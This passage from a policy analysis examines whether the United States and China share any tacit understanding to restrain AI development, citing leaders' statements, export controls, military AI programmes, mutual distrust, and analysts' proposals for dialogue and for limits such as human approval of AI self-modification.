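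### Signs of unspoken restraint

There might still be evidence of an unspoken understanding, such as one government acting or holding back because of the other, making an offer that depended on the other's conduct, or sending a signal that the other acknowledged.

One of Trump's posts comes close to describing an understanding, but one against restraint. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." He almost certainly meant leaving the rules alone, not freezing development, since Mint reports that he had recently urged American companies not to slow down. If Xi privately agreed, the two governments had an understanding not to hold their companies back. Xi's public remarks about human control neither confirm this nor rule it out.

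The statements on human control look more like a signal and a reply. Xi raised the subject in September, and in November Bessent claimed an agreement on it. But Xi was talking about developing AI, while Bessent was talking about its use in war. Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race.

Trump's openness to moderate regulation is the nearest thing to a conditional offer. His condition, that the rules should not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", concerns their cost to American companies. He did not say he would slow American developers if Xi slowed Chinese ones. The Soviet Union was much clearer in 1959, when it promised not to resume nuclear tests unless the West did. Neither Trump nor Xi is known to have said anything similar about training AI models.

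DigiChina's *Forum* describes six months of mutual de-escalation up to May 2026, in which both sides eased some export controls under their declared trade truce. But easier access to chips would help China to develop AI faster, and the truce has worked imperfectly. Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before Beijing's controls, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by HeadTopics.

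The strongest sign against mutual restraint came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips and rented computing power. HeadTopics reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion. The rule broke no agreement on AI, since none covers chips, but a government hoping for mutual restraint would have had good reason to wait a week before tightening the limits.

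Military plans also continued. On 30 September, days after the Washington summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than an enemy. Neither programme contradicts Bessent's account of Shenzhen, because a commander could approve a mission that machines then carry out. But both make it harder to keep humans involved under pressure, and neither government can easily check how much human involvement the other has kept.

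The public record offers little support for a private understanding between the two leaders, because the statements and actions that bear most directly on the pace of AI development favour competition. Such an understanding could still exist without leaving a public trace.

### Why each side distrusts limits

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They had reason to be suspicious in Geneva, since the United States was asking them to discuss the dangers of AI while denying them the best chips. Sullivan added that Beijing was less convinced than Washington that AGI was near, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract.

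His account is second-hand, because he is an American describing Chinese motives. China's report of the Geneva talks supports what he says about export controls, but his point about abstract risks may be out of date, because Chinese official guidance now covers them.

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that formal talks on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue that same week, so Mehta was too pessimistic about talks, but the two countries still have no agreement on the pace of AI development.

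Some Americans also doubt what Beijing says about its aims. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a suspicion in Washington that China's focus on practical uses might hide an AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere". Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power rather than by strategic choice. If he is right, Chinese negotiators might support limits on AGI mainly to slow the United States down.

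The Los Angeles Times cites two precedents for that fear, China's entry to the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Officials in Washington later concluded that both agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage.

The two fears make a fair limit hard to design. Beijing could call a limit a trap if it held both countries at their present level, since the United States would keep its lead, and Washington could say the same if China could catch up before the limit applied. Negotiators might resolve this by offering something in return, such as chips, but a tacit limit would have to seem fair to both sides without such a bargain.

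### What analysts expect

The most hopeful argument is in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a prize essay by an undergraduate, Charlie Andrade. He counts about two dozen organisations at the frontier in the two countries, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade policy had to influence in 2019. Because there are so few developers, he argues, the two governments could reach them directly, and the institutions that oversee them are young enough to change. Each country would also suffer from a catastrophe in the other, so both have an interest in sharing warnings.

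Andrade proposes that AI systems should not modify themselves without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on their own. Developers would test each frontier model against these three limits before release. The limit on self-modification could slow development considerably if people had to examine every change, but hardly at all if they approved a month's changes at once.

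His argument is weaker on the companies' ties to the state. He describes most frontier developers as closely tied to their governments, yet he also mentions the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Having few companies makes an agreement easier to enforce but does not give either government a reason to want one.

Other supporters of the talks have more modest aims. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing forum modelled partly on the two countries' talks about military incidents at sea. They find that such dialogues last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, especially in cyberattacks and biology. The two governments share these enemies, so neither has to give up an advantage over the other.

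Several analysts don't think the talks should aim at limits. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer an exchange of technical practice to anything like arms control. They would keep export controls and policy on open models off the agenda, and send technical experts along with senior officials to avoid a repeat of Geneva. Their approach would probably make the talks easier to sustain, but it sets aside the chip restrictions that Beijing complains about most.

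A Chinese scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* likewise calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a common vocabulary. After the May summit, Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition had not changed and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. The next two summits fit that forecast and a similar one by Bharath Reddy.

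The hopeful and sceptical analysts therefore expect similar results in the short term. They differ over whether warnings and shared tests could later lead to restraint. The scientists' meeting that preceded the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is a precedent. But Eisenhower was already interested in a halt, and Trump has shown no such interest.

Beijing may also be content for the talks to continue without a result. Ko Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan told Emarat Al Youm that Xi aimed to draw matters out and keep talking. The same newspaper reports that analysts expect more ceremony than progress at the Miami summit. HeadTopics reports that Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told clients to raise any requests with Beijing before the summit, because Democrats take control of Congress in January. Democrats could restrain Trump's tariffs, but many also want tighter controls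 on technology exports to China.
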